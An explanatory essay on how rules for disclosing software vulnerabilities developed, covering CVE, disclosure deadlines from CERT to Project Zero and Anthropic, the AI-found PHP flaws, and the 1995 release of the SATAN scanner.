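# How past cyber capabilities shaped the rules on software vulnerabilities, and what they teach about AI models

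## What has to be decided when someone finds a software vulnerability?

A software vulnerability is a flaw in a program that lets someone make it do what its owner did not allow. Nearly every large program has some. Since the 1990s, researchers, software companies and governments have argued over who should learn of these flaws and how soon, who may hold the tools for finding and using them, and which flaws a state may keep secret for its spies and police to use. A few of the resulting rules are laws, but many more are company policies or habits.

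The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University has handled reports of software flaws for decades. *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*, which the center published, reduces the decisions to two questions that everyone involved keeps asking: what should they do with what they know, and who else needs to know what, and when? The work is over when they have nothing left to do and nobody else needs to know anything.

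### One flaw, from discovery to repair

In an invented example, a company sells a program called Ferry, which hospitals and law firms use to receive large files from outsiders. Ferry stores each file under the name the sender gave it. The programmers never checked whether a name could point to another folder, so a stranger who picks the right name can overwrite Ferry's own files and take over the machine. This kind of mistake is common. CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year* (2026) lists "external control of file name or path" among the five most common weaknesses in vulnerabilities that attackers are confirmed to have exploited.

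A researcher, called the finder, notices the missing check. Ferry's flaw is now a zero-day, a vulnerability that the software's maker does not know about or has not yet fixed. Some writers use the term only for flaws that attackers exploit before a patch exists, as in *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* (2026), a briefing from the AI policy think tank IAPS.

A vulnerability does no damage until somebody writes an exploit, meaning code or a procedure that uses the flaw to gain access or cause harm. Writing one for Ferry might take an afternoon. Writing one for a web browser is much harder, because the browser runs web pages inside a sealed compartment and an attacker may have to chain several flaws to get out. According to IAPS, a sophisticated exploit can take a human expert days or weeks, and researchers have cut that to hours with AI models. Honest finders write exploits too, usually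 harmless ones, to convince the maker that the flaw is real.

The finder reports the flaw to the company that makes the software. Staff there have to reproduce it and decide how urgent it is compared with other reported flaws. Many reports fail at this stage. CERT/CC warns that some leave out the details needed to reproduce the flaw, while others describe one the company already knows about. If the company does not answer, or if other firms have built the same faulty code into their products, a coordinator such as CERT/CC can mediate between the parties.

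Ferry's programmers then write a patch, a change to the software that removes the vulnerability. They test it and release it with a public notice. The hospital is still running the old version and becomes safer only when its technicians install the patch. CERT/CC's chart of who does what lists only the user organisation for this last phase.

### CVE identifiers

The notice needs to identify the flaw by a name that everyone uses. Otherwise the company, the finder and the hospital's scanning software may each describe it differently, and nobody can be sure that two warnings concern the same flaw. CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifiers provide that name. Each contains a year and a serial number, as in CVE-2026-1731, and the CVE Program defines it as referring to one specific vulnerability.

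MITRE, an American non-profit, launched the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme in 1999 with US government money, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Unveils Roadmap to Modernize CVE Program*. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, oversees it. IBM's *What is CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures)?* explains that anyone may submit a flaw. More than 460 authorised organisations around the world now assign the CVE numbers.

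MITRE's vulnerability catalogue is used worldwide but depends on funding from one government. In April 2025, when the US federal contract was about to run out, KrebsOnSecurity's *Funding Expires for Key Cyber Vulnerability Database* (2025) reported that MITRE would add no new entries after 16 April. MITRE's Barsoum warned of damage to national databases, security tools, incident response and critical infrastructure, though the programme survived.

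The catalogue is also growing fast. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 entries for 2026 by 13 November. Another tracker showed 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for the whole of 2025. VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributes most of the increase to people searching code with AI. A CVE count measures how many flaws people find and register, so a doubling does not mean that software became twice as bad.

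Attackers exploit only a small share of the vulnerabilities in the catalogue. VulnCheck puts that share at a steady 1.4% or so, which would come to about 1,400 of this year's entries. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that the company's threat researchers counted 141 exploited vulnerabilities between January and August, already more than the 127 they recorded for all of 2025. The two firms must be counting differently. On either count, most flaws are never exploited, which is why Abdullahi (2026), in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, advises security teams to set priorities by evidence of exploitation and by what a machine is exposed to, and to rely less on severity scores.

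### Between the patch and its installation

CISA keeps a separate list, the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, of flaws that attackers are known to have used. These flaws are the priority for patching, but organisations are getting slower at fixing them. Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026), a summary of the telecoms company's yearly study of data breaches, found that organisations fully fixed only 26% of the listed flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. CyberScoop reports that the sample covered more than 13,000 organisations and that the typical one had 16 such flaws to fix, up from 11.

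*Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) explains this by the growing number of repairs needed. Abbasi works for Qualys, which supplied Verizon with more than a billion repair records. The post counts each copy of a flaw on each machine separately, and the total rose from 68.7 million copies to 527.3 million in four years. Organisations closed more of them than ever before, and the median time from detection to closure held at 9 days (Verizon's 43 days is a different measure, so the two do not conflict). But four weeks after a flaw entered CISA's list, 35% of copies were still open in 2025, up from 27% in 2024, and about 9% had no near-term prospect of repair. Qualys sells software for managing this problem and the post ends with a pitch for it, but the count is hard to dismiss. It stops at the end of 2025, before the surge in new entries in 2026.

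Some users have good reasons to patch slowly. A hospital may be unable to take a system offline, and a water utility may run equipment whose maker no longer issues patches. IAPS cites a survey of 150 organisations that run industrial control equipment. Only 15% applied patches at least monthly. Nearly half blamed a shortage of staff or expertise, and about as many feared the downtime.

As soon as Ferry's patch is out, attackers can compare the old version with the new one, see which lines changed, and work back to the flaw. Greig reports that Google's researchers think attackers may now find it easier to automate this comparison with AI tools than to discover new zero-days. The researchers attribute the year's rise in exploitation to the quick, targeted use of high-risk exploits rather than to a large number of new zero-days. One of their examples is a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access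 software, which an AI research agent had found on its own. A group of attackers was exploiting the flaw within four days of its publication, and five more groups were doing so within seven days.

Figures on how quickly attackers exploit flaws vary widely, mainly because they are measured from different events. Google's security arm Mandiant counts from the release of the patch. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives Mandiant's averages as 63 days in 2018 and minus 1 day in 2024, and Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) estimates minus 7 days for the latest year. A negative number means that exploitation came before the patch. IAPS reproduces another series, which counts from public disclosure and falls from 2.3 years in 2018 to 20 hours in April 2026. Both series leave out the great majority of flaws, which are never exploited, and a few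 zero-days that attackers held for months can pull an average well below zero. Still, both series fall steeply, and a hospital that needs 43 days to patch is too slow by the latest figure in either.

So the moment of publication is awkward. The same notice that lets the careful user act also reaches the attacker, who is often quicker.

### What the finder can do

The finder of the Ferry flaw can tell the maker, publish, sell, keep quiet, or break into hospitals.

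In coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the software's maker first and publishes after a fix or an agreed period. The maker gets time to write the patch, the finder gets credit and perhaps a reward (a "bug bounty"), and users get a fix when they learn of the flaw. Until then, users cannot protect themselves because they do not know that anything is wrong, and a second person may find the flaw. CERT/CC notes that a leak becomes more likely the longer the secret is kept and the more parties share it. A maker that faces no publication date can also put off the repair.

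CERT/CC's *Disclosure Choices* describes partial forms of disclosure. The maker may warn only its customers, which can work if it knows them all but cannot work for open-source software that anyone may have copied. Or the finder may announce that Ferry has a serious flaw but withhold the technical details, so that users can switch the program off while attackers still have to find the flaw.

Full disclosure means publishing everything at once, often with a working exploit. Its defenders argue that customers deserve to know about flaws in what they bought, that other researchers can check the claim, and that public embarrassment is the best way to get a reluctant company to act. Full disclosure helps a hospital with a skilled security team, which can block Ferry at the network's edge the same evening, but it hurts hospitals without one, as well as the company. CERT/CC, which has watched many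 such cases, concludes that a warning without a remedy can give attackers the advantage until one is available.

Selling a vulnerability usually pays the finder best. IAPS argues that brokers, criminals and states pay more for high-risk flaws than the software's maker does, especially in open-source projects, whose volunteers can offer little or nothing. A sale benefits the finder and the buyer but leaves everyone who runs Ferry with a risk they have no way of knowing about. Germany has tried to change these incentives with a public programme that pays researchers to find flaws in open-source software and maintainers to fix them.

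A finder may also tell no one, sometimes because a contract forbids disclosure and sometimes in the hope that no one else will look in the same place. That hope is hard to assess because, as CERT/CC points out, data on undisclosed flaws are inherently scarce. When a government keeps a vulnerability secret for intelligence, police or military use, this is called retention. Retaining a flaw in Ferry gives the government's agencies a way into foreign machines that run it, but leaves its own hospitals, which also run Ferry, exposed.

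Someone who finds a flaw can also use it to break into systems. Exploited vulnerabilities were the most common entry point in breaches where Verizon knew how the attackers got in, accounting for 31% of them. CyberScoop reports that money was the motive in 88% of all breaches. Attackers gain from a flaw only while it stays secret or unpatched. Every break-in leaves traces that may let an investigator work out how it was done, so an attacker with a valuable zero-day has some reason to use it sparingly.

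### What a state can do

Governments have different tools for different choices on that list. The mildest is advice and the norms that grow up around it, which don't stop a finder who would rather sell the flaw. In its guide, CERT/CC urges companies to presume that a person who reports a flaw means well, and an international standard, ISO/IEC 30111, describes how a maker should handle the report. For private companies, CISA's list of exploited flaws is also only advice.

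Retention rules apply to the state itself, whose agencies also find and buy vulnerabilities. Some governments have an equities process, a procedure for deciding whether to keep a vulnerability secret or tell the software's maker about it.

Through export licensing, a government can forbid firms to send certain software, equipment or know-how abroad without permission. This restrains law-abiding sellers who trade across borders, but not criminals who operate only within the country. Export controls can also cover hardware, and IAPS wants the United States to maintain its controls to preserve its lead in the computing power behind advanced AI.

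A state can also require people to report, and what they must report matters a good deal. According to IAPS, China channels newly discovered vulnerabilities to the state, which either passes them to the software's maker or keeps them for attacks. This gives officials knowledge of unpatched flaws, which they could use or fail to keep secret. Under the American Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, firms instead report attacks on them, so the reports mostly concern harm already under way.

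### Why the old cases matter again

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public and gave it to about 50 organisations under the name Project Glasswing. The model finds and exploits software flaws with little human help, so one private company had decided who could use a powerful tool and whose software it would examine first. Schneier on Security's *Mythos Sets the World on Edge* argues that a company should not make such choices alone, and it predicts eventual regulation. Those who draft the rules will want precedents, and the closest are the disputes over earlier tools and secret flaws.

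Precedents mislead if one assumes that every rule resulted from whatever happened just before it. For example, NIST, the US standards agency, runs a database that adds severity scores and other details to CVE entries, and in 2026 it stopped trying to analyse every one. Mythos appeared the same year, but the backlog began in early 2024, according to the agency's notice (NIST, 2026). MeriTalk's *NIST Changing CVE Enrichment for Vulnerability Database* (2026) records a 263% rise in filings between 2020 and 2025. NIST analysed nearly 42,000 entries in 2025, more than in any earlier year, and still fell behind. AI may well have added to the pressure. The later sections check case by case whether the event led to the rule. A draft of the rule that predates the event counts against a link, and officials naming the event as their reason at the time counts in favour of one.

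## How did deadlines for publishing vulnerabilities arise, and why are they being shortened?

On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a self-copying program onto the internet. The Morris worm entered Unix machines through a debugging option in the mail program sendmail, through a flaw in a small service called fingerd, and by guessing passwords. It infected the same machines repeatedly until they slowed to a halt. A rough estimate at the time was that it infected 6,000 machines, about a tenth of the internet. Programmers at Berkeley, MIT and Purdue analysed the worm and had repairs ready within a day or so. But they had no agreed way to get the repairs to everyone who needed them, and some sites had already disconnected from the network that carried them.

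DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, responded within weeks by funding a Computer Emergency Response Team at Carnegie Mellon, now the CERT Coordination Center. A deadline for publishing vulnerabilities took another twelve years.

### Secrecy, Bugtraq and the 45 days

In its early years, CERT passed each reported flaw to the software's maker and published an advisory once a fix was available. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier wrote in a 2001 essay, *Full Disclosure*, that this gave makers no reason to hurry. He said that some flaws went unfixed for years and that some makers threatened the researchers who had found them. Schneier had taken a side in the dispute, but his complaint was common.

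In 1993 Scott Chasin started Bugtraq, a mailing list where anyone could publish the full details of a vulnerability, a practice known as full disclosure. Readers could test their own machines the same day, but attackers could use the details just as quickly. The list gave people who found vulnerabilities an alternative to CERT, and a software maker that ignored a private report now risked having the vulnerability published.

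In October 2000, CERT changed its policy so that it would publish every flaw 45 days after the first report, whether or not the maker had a patch. It could publish earlier if attackers were already using the flaw, or later if the repair required changing a technical standard. That same year, a researcher known as Rain Forest Puppy circulated a policy that gave makers five working days to answer a report before the finder could publish. The timing seems to have resulted more from seven years of competition from Bugtraq, which had made indefinite secrecy hard to maintain, than from any single incident.

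### The quarrel over "information anarchy"

A year later Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's security response centre, attacked the Bugtraq style in *It's Time to End Information Anarchy*. He argued that many attackers cannot turn a vague warning into a working exploit, so publishing step-by-step instructions gives them what they lack. The instructions do little for administrators, who can install a patch without understanding the flaw. Many administrators install patches late or never, which leaves their systems open to attackers who follow the instructions.

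As evidence, Culp cited five recent worms, including Code Red and Nimda, that used techniques researchers had already published. All five attacked flaws that already had patches. These cases support the claim that people patch slowly and that exploit details help attackers in the meantime. They are poor evidence against warning users about a flaw that has no patch yet, and Culp said his essay was not a call to stop discussing vulnerabilities.

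The argument for full disclosure is that keeping a flaw secret harms users every day and does little to protect them. The software's maker pays for the repair, while customers suffer most of the damage from a break-in, so a maker under no pressure will put the repair off. Attackers may already know about the flaw, in which case secrecy keeps only the victims ignorant. Users who know about it can protect themselves before a patch exists. The claim about attackers was the weak point in 2001, because nobody had measured how often two people find the same flaw.

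Schneier answered Culp that the flaws exist whether or not anyone publishes them, and that a return to secrecy would bring back the makers' old habits. But he also wanted finders to give the maker a few weeks' notice, announce a publication date and keep to it. The two sides were therefore closer than their language suggests. They still disagreed about how much detail to publish and how long to wait, and a deadline settles the second question. In 2003 the Organization for Internet Safety, a group of software makers and security firms that included Microsoft, published guidelines that set 30 days as the normal time for producing a fix.

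### Does publication speed up patches?

*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (2008), by Ashish Arora, Rahul Telang and Hao Xu, models when a software maker releases a patch. In simplified form, the maker chooses the release day τ that minimises C(τ) + λL(τ). C is the cost of developing the patch, which rises if the work is rushed, L is users' losses from attacks, and λ, a number between 0 and 1, is the share of those losses that the maker bears. The best day for society is the one that minimises C(τ) + L(τ), so the maker releases too late whenever λ is below 1. A deadline for publishing the flaw makes delay more expensive for the maker, because users' losses, and therefore the maker's share of them, rise once the flaw is public. The model also gives a reason not to set the deadline at zero, since users would then be exposed before any maker could finish the patch.

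*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang, 2010) combined records from CERT and from SecurityFocus, the company that ran Bugtraq. It found that publishing a still-unpatched flaw made a patch nearly two and a half times as likely to appear at any given moment. An earlier version estimated that immediate publication brought patches forward by about 29 days. Makers also responded faster to severe flaws, and open-source projects patched faster than commercial firms.

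This is good evidence that publication prompts makers to act, but less direct evidence that the threat of publication does. The records come from years when CERT's 45-day deadline was already in place, so they mostly compare flaws that were already public with flaws that soon would be. Publication also wasn't random, and finders may have published early the flaws that were easy to fix or hard to ignore.

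Deadlines may work partly because publishing a vulnerability can lower the software maker's share price. In a 2007 study of about 150 vulnerability announcements, Telang and Wattal found that a software maker lost around 0.6% of its market value on the day of the announcement, and more if it had no patch to offer. Volunteer projects don't face this pressure because they have no shares.

The harms of disclosure are harder to judge. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) used decoy computers to count attacks in *Does Information Security Attack Frequency Increase with Vulnerability Disclosure?* When a software maker patched a previously secret flaw, attacks on it jumped and later declined. Attackers were evidently learning about flaws from the patches, twenty years before AI models made that easy.

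### Project Zero's ninety days

By 2010 companies that found or bought flaws were setting their own deadlines for publishing them. The Zero Day Initiative, a firm's programme for buying flaws from researchers, gave software makers six months. Google's security staff proposed 60 days for critical flaws. The range of deadlines, from five working days to six months, suggests that people chose them by judgement and habit.

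In July 2014, Google founded Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software from any maker. It gave makers 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. That winter, the team published several Windows flaws before Microsoft had patched them, one just two days before a scheduled fix. After Microsoft protested, Google kept the deadline but added a 14-day grace period for makers with a patch on the way. ITPro's *Google's Project Zero rolls out automatic 90-day disclosures* describes another case, from 2018, in which the team disclosed a significant flaw in Microsoft's Edge browser after the 90 days had run out.

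Security Magazine reported that after five years, makers were fixing 97.7% of the vulnerabilities Project Zero reported within the deadline. That figure is impressive, but it has no comparison group, and Project Zero reports mostly to companies with paid security staff.

The team kept changing what it disclosed and when. Until 2019 it published at 90 days or when the maker fixed the flaw, whichever came first. Willis (2020) announced a trial in which the team would always wait the full 90 days, to give makers time for thorough patches and users time to install them. The team hoped that makers who wanted more time for installation would release patches earlier. It saw no significant shift in patch timelines, and Willis (2021) replaced the trial with "90 + 30", under which the team waited another 30 days to publish technical details if the maker patched within the deadline. Willis (2025) announced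 a further trial, in which the team named the affected product within about a week of reporting a flaw, without describing the flaw. One aim was to speed up the delivery of fixes that a chip maker had finished but phone makers had not yet passed on to users.

### Governments adopt the practice

Governments were late to address publication deadlines. The Dutch national cybersecurity centre issued guidance in 2013 that suggested 60 days for software. In 2020 CISA ordered civilian federal agencies to publish policies for receiving vulnerability reports from outside finders. If a maker doesn't respond, CISA may publish a vulnerability 45 days after its first attempt to contact the maker, the same period CERT chose in 2000. The European Union's NIS2 directive of 2022 requires every member state to name a coordinator that can help finders and makers negotiate a timeline for publication.

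In each of these cases, officials wrote down a practice that finders already followed. The government had some part in shaping that practice, since CERT was federally funded from the start and its 45-day deadline gave later finders an example. But no legislature chose 45 or 90 days, and finders who disliked either deadline could ignore it.

### Why the clocks are getting shorter

Silvanovich (2026) announced in *Policy and Disclosure* on 13 November that Project Zero was abandoning its "90 + 30" policy. The team now publishes a vulnerability 90 days after reporting it, whether or not it has been patched. This period will drop to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028.

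Three days later, Anthropic published *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026). For reports sent from 1 January 2027, the company will allow 30 days for flaws of high or critical severity and 45 days for all others, down from 90 days for both. If a maintainer does not answer, Anthropic will aim to bring in an outside coordinator after 15 days instead of 30.

Anthropic gives two reasons for shortening deadlines. The old norms were based on people writing fixes at human speed, but models can now help. The norms were also based on a second finder being unlikely, but a flaw that one model can find is increasingly likely to be found by someone running another model. Anthropic says it is seeing more of this rediscovery as models improve, but its announcement gives no rate. Rediscovery reduces the value of keeping a flaw secret for long, but if fixes did not also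 get faster, a shorter deadline would mean more published flaws without patches.

Silvanovich also cites rediscovery and adds two reasons from her team's experience. The first is that attackers can now work back from a patch to an exploit so fast that assuming no delay is "a reasonable, though imperfect, model". Withholding details for a month after the patch therefore protects hardly anyone and may give users a false sense of safety. The second is that Project Zero finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year, so it can no longer argue with each maker about whether a particular fix counts. A fixed date avoids those arguments, and software can apply it.

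The two policies differ on the period after a patch. Anthropic still thinks a pause is useful and will withhold full technical details for 30 days, down from 45. The table shows how the policies apply to a serious flaw that the maker patches 20 days after the report, and to one that it never patches.

| Policy | Full details if patched on day 20 | Publication if never patched |
|---|---|---|
| Project Zero, 2021 to November 2026 | day 50 | day 90 |
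| Project Zero, now | day 90 | day 90 |
| Project Zero, from February 2027 | day 60 | day 60 |
| Project Zero, from January 2028 | day 30 | day 30 |
| Anthropic, until the end of 2026 | day 65 | day 90 |
| Anthropic, from January 2027 | day 50 | day 30 |

Project Zero's current rule is more generous to makers that patch quickly than the rule it replaced. The pressure on makers comes from the later steps.

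They also differ on severity. Anthropic gives makers more time to fix less serious flaws. Project Zero refuses to, arguing that severity affects how much damage a flaw can do but not how likely an attacker is to find it. That is true, but a maker with fifty open reports has to choose which to fix first, and equal deadlines push it to treat minor and grave flaws alike. When Project Zero consulted makers, they raised a similar worry, that a tight deadline might pull staff onto its reports and away from worse flaws that others had reported. They also feared that some firms would decide the deadline was impossible and stop trying. Silvanovich cites these worries and the harm to users if unfixed flaws came out at once to explain why the deadline is being shortened in steps.

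Both policies have exceptions. Anthropic will negotiate a timeline for flaws in critical infrastructure and other software that is hard to update, and for flaws that require a change to an internet standard. Anthropic and Project Zero both publish after seven days when attackers are already using the flaw. Project Zero's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* also allows a delay when publishing would cause widespread harm that waiting could prevent. The team has granted this exception five times in twelve years, including for Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in processor design.

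Anthropic has not published some serious flaws that it reported to maintainers more than 90 days ago, although its own policy called for publication. It has given the maintainers 30 more days, after which it will put the reports on its public dashboard. *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (Zorz, 2026) points out that these flaws have already passed a deadline three times as long as the new one. Anthropic's reluctance to publish them is understandable, but a deadline has much less effect if the finder does not enforce it.

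### PHP and OpenAI's five stages

OpenAI has not set a fixed deadline for publishing vulnerabilities. Its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) covered flaws that the company finds in other people's software, including those that AI agents find. In October 2026, after a hard test of the idea, OpenAI added a plan for critical flaws in software that many products share.

The test was PHP, the language behind as many as 70% of websites. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, the security firm Calif found a critical flaw with the model GPT-5.6 Sol, and another firm, Wiz, independently found it and a second one. The partners spent two months secretly preparing protections. *How the security community found the PHP flaws* (Krazit, 2026) reports that the arrangement broke down just before the release on 21 October. Many sites went dark as a precaution. *PHP2Shell and the Future of AI-Discovered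 Vulnerability Disclosure* (Syed and Khan, 2026) notes that Amazon's cloud division had seen attempts to exploit PHP before the disclosure, though Amazon was unsure whether any had succeeded on real systems and nothing showed that the attackers had used AI.

Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, lays out the five stages that OpenAI drew from this:

1. Maintainers, researchers and technical partners confirm the flaw and build a fix, then set AI models to look for ways around it.
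2. Affected organisations get a head start. A hosting company might test a workaround, for instance, or a security firm might write a filter that blocks the attack.
3. The group brings in governments. For PHP these included the White House, CISA and foreign partners.
4. Once the fix and the date are settled, maintainers tell a wider circle of distributors and operators.
5. After the patch ships, the group publishes guidance and helps operators install it.

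Under the plan, maintainers make the final decision about who learns of a vulnerability early. They should consider how many others an organisation protects, how long it needs to act, and whether it can keep the information secret.

This is coordinated disclosure with many more insiders, and CERT has long warned that leaks become more likely as more people are told. OpenAI has asked for advice on this problem and on how long the secret period should last. The PHP case shows how hard it is to choose that length. A 30-day deadline starting in August would have expired about halfway through the work, but two months of secrecy was also risky, because two firms had found the same flaw and someone was probing PHP before the announcement. Outsiders also don't need a leak from an insider. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarises an argument by Anil Madhavapeddy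 that AI agents can build exploits from clues that open-source projects leave in public as they work.

The PHP case also supports the older complaint that software makers delay acting on reports. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, traces one of the flaws to a security audit in 2024. PHP's security team disagreed about which repair would break the least, nobody at the time knew how to use the flaw to take over a machine, and the few people who understood the code were busy. Work on a fix stopped and restarted for months. It is not obvious that a deadline would have helped this small, overworked group choose a repair.

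### The volunteers' objection

In Arora and Telang's model, a software maker could patch vulnerabilities faster but prefers not to. Many open-source projects do not fit this model because their maintainers are volunteers or a few employees, and AI has multiplied the reports they receive.

Daniel Stenberg maintains curl, a data-transfer program with billions of installations. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026), the slides for a talk in October, describes two waves of reports. Reports in the first wave confidently described invented flaws and cited functions that do not exist, which led curl to end its bug bounty at the start of February 2026. Then good reports began to arrive in large numbers. These are easy to generate, but each takes hours or days to assess, and better reports take longer. They rarely contain a fix, and several people running the same tools often send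 duplicates. Once Stenberg's team has confirmed a flaw, it can usually fix it quickly.

That last detail weakens one of Anthropic's two reasons. Models that write patches speed up a step that was already short. Deciding whether a report describes a real vulnerability takes longer, and a shorter deadline leaves less time for it.

Anthropic's own figures also show few confirmed fixes. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026), outside reviewers had checked 6,376 of the company's candidate flaws by 2 November and confirmed 94% of them. But of 5,087 entries marked as disclosed, Anthropic listed only 217 as fixed. A later article, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026), gives 629 confirmed patches for the same number of disclosed flaws, which were spread over 680 projects. EconoTimes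 does not explain the difference, and maintainers may fix flaws without telling Anthropic. Even the higher count is only about 12% of the disclosed flaws. Some of the reports were recent, so the share will rise, but it would have to rise a great deal before most maintainers could meet a 30-day limit.

Rapid patching burdens large organisations too. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that Microsoft fixed a record 622 flaws in one monthly release in July and that Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model had found.

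The laboratories have responded by offering maintainers help. Anthropic says it will send guidance with each report, and a patch where possible, and will agree on a pace with a project before sending it a large batch. Maintainers can also apply for six months of its Claude service free. The Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing* lists up to $100 million in model credits for the project and $4 million in donations to open-source organisations. Only the donations can pay people to read reports, because the credits buy computing.

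Anthropic also offers a free service, OSS Scanner, which scans projects that opt in. *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers* (Kovacs, 2026) explains that Anthropic sends the results to these projects without human review. The new deadlines do not cover these reports. The projects learn about possible vulnerabilities sooner, but they have to check the reports themselves. When it launched the service, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that its efforts so far had not reduced the risk enough.

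OpenAI pays for some of the checking. In the programme it announced in June, security engineers review what the models find and help to fix it (OpenAI, *Patch the Planet*, 2026). *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026), by Trail of Bits, the firm that supplied dozens of those engineers, reports 64 proposed code changes across 19 projects in the first week. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a similar pilot by GitHub and Microsoft, which reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. This kind of help best addresses Stenberg's complaint, but it depends on skilled people, so it will reach few of the projects that need it.

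Some maintainers go further and argue that vulnerability reports no longer deserve special treatment. In *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, Valsorda (2026), who used to lead security for the Go programming language, argues that maintainers owed finders a quick answer because finders offered rare insight and kept it confidential. Valsorda thinks neither the insight nor the confidentiality is worth much now that maintainers and attackers can run a model themselves. This overstates the case for difficult flaws, since the PHP work relied on specialists and a model with restricted access. For ordinary flaws, special treatment is already starting to end. Under rules that Rudra (2026) reported on 1 December in *Ignore Linux Kernel Maintainers for 7 Days, Face Consequences*, flaws that people find in the Linux kernel with AI go through the public process with no period of secrecy, because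 so many people find the same flaws that secrecy only delays the fix.

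## Did the public release of hacking tools do the harm that was predicted?

An attacker who reads about a vulnerability still has to find machines that have it and break into them, and free programs can help with both. In April 1995 Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema released SATAN, a program that let anyone on the internet look for vulnerable machines, and several security experts predicted a catastrophe. The dispute over SATAN and later tools mixes three claims: that releasing a tool causes a visible disaster, that it raises the ordinary level of attacks, and that it makes defenders fix more vulnerabilities. Each claim can be true without the others, and the evidence for each is different.

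### What SATAN did

SATAN stood for Security Administrator Tool for Analyzing Networks. Farmer had already written COPS, which checked a single machine from the inside. In their 1993 paper *Improving the Security of Your Site by Breaking Into it*, Farmer and Venema argued that administrators should examine their systems as an intruder would. SATAN did this across a network.

The user opened SATAN in a web browser, entered the address of a machine or a whole network, and chose a light, normal or heavy scan. *A Look at SATAN* (Fisher, 1995), written for the US Energy Department's incident response team, describes these levels. A light scan listed the machines that answered and some of the services they offered. A normal scan also connected to services such as mail and file transfer to work out which operating system was running and which flaws it might have. A heavy scan looked for further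 known mistakes, such as a public folder that strangers could write to. Often SATAN only had to read a service's greeting, because many services sent their version number to anyone who connected.

SATAN listed the problems it found, with a tutorial on each. Venema (1995), in *satan*, stressed that the tool did not exploit them. The flaws were not new either. CERT/CC's *Security Administrator Tool for Analyzing Networks (SATAN)* (1995) cites earlier warnings, some from 1991, for most of the checks. CERT/CC still thought that an easy, widely available scanner increased the threat to sites that had ignored those warnings. It also pointed out that SATAN could scan machines the user had not named, and that others could add code that broke into systems.

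### The warnings and Parker's alternative

Farmer and Venema released SATAN in stages. According to a *Summary* on a mailing list for Sun administrators, selected experts received it on 24 February, selected major sites on 15 March, and the public on 5 April. CERT/CC used the interval to test an early version and published its advice two days before the public release.

The press was alarmed anyway. Pessimists Archive's *Before MYTHOS, SATAN* (2026), a post sponsored by a free-speech organisation, collects the reactions to SATAN and compares them with those to Anthropic's Mythos. Paul Cubbage of the research firm Dataquest likened SATAN's release to mailing automatic rifles to 5,000 random addresses. Mike Higgins, who led the Defense Department's computer-security team, compared it to handing a gun to a 12-year-old. Donn Parker, a veteran security consultant at SRI, expected the internet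 to be "completely wrecked in a sea of information anarchy". Six years later, Scott Culp of Microsoft also complained of information anarchy.

Parker wanted SATAN's authors to control who received it, much as governments then controlled encryption. There is a reasonable case for this, because a teenager looking for targets cannot show that he runs a network, as an administrator can. An attacker who has to write his own scanner may also never do so.

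Farmer replied that "controlled dissemination of information doesn't work". Kevin Mitnick, the most famous hacker of the day, had recently stolen a copy of the program during a break-in. If criminals would get it anyway, control would mainly keep it from honest administrators. The theft only partly supports Farmer's argument, since one skilled thief with a copy is a smaller problem than thousands of unskilled users. Farmer also accepted that some people would suffer serious damage, but he thought the release was justified because administrators would finally fix their machines once they knew that anyone could test them.

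Silicon Graphics, where Farmer worked on security, fired him in March. The Los Angeles Times reported that the company had come under considerable pressure to discipline him. According to a magazine report that Pessimists Archive cites, the Justice Department had threatened to investigate the company. Farmer soon found a job at Sun Microsystems, and SATAN came out on schedule.

### The months after April 1995

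People downloaded more than 10,000 copies within a few weeks, and the internet kept working. A month after the release, Parker conceded to the Los Angeles Times that his predictions had not come true. He suggested that they still would, but they never did.

It is harder to establish whether SATAN raised the ordinary level of attacks. CERT/CC's *CERT Coordination Center Statistics* record 2,341 incidents in 1994 and 2,412 in 1995, a rise of 3%, compared with 75% the year before. CERT/CC noted that other response teams were taking some of the reports, that experienced sites were handling repeat incidents themselves, and that its own staff had become better at recognising several reports as one large incident. It did not conclude that attackers had lost interest. In *Security Incidents on the Internet*, Howard (1998) reconstructed the incidents from CERT/CC's records and found a slight fall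 in 1995. Over the seven years he studied, break-ins grew more slowly than the number of machines online. If SATAN caused a wave of attacks, it was too small to show in these figures.

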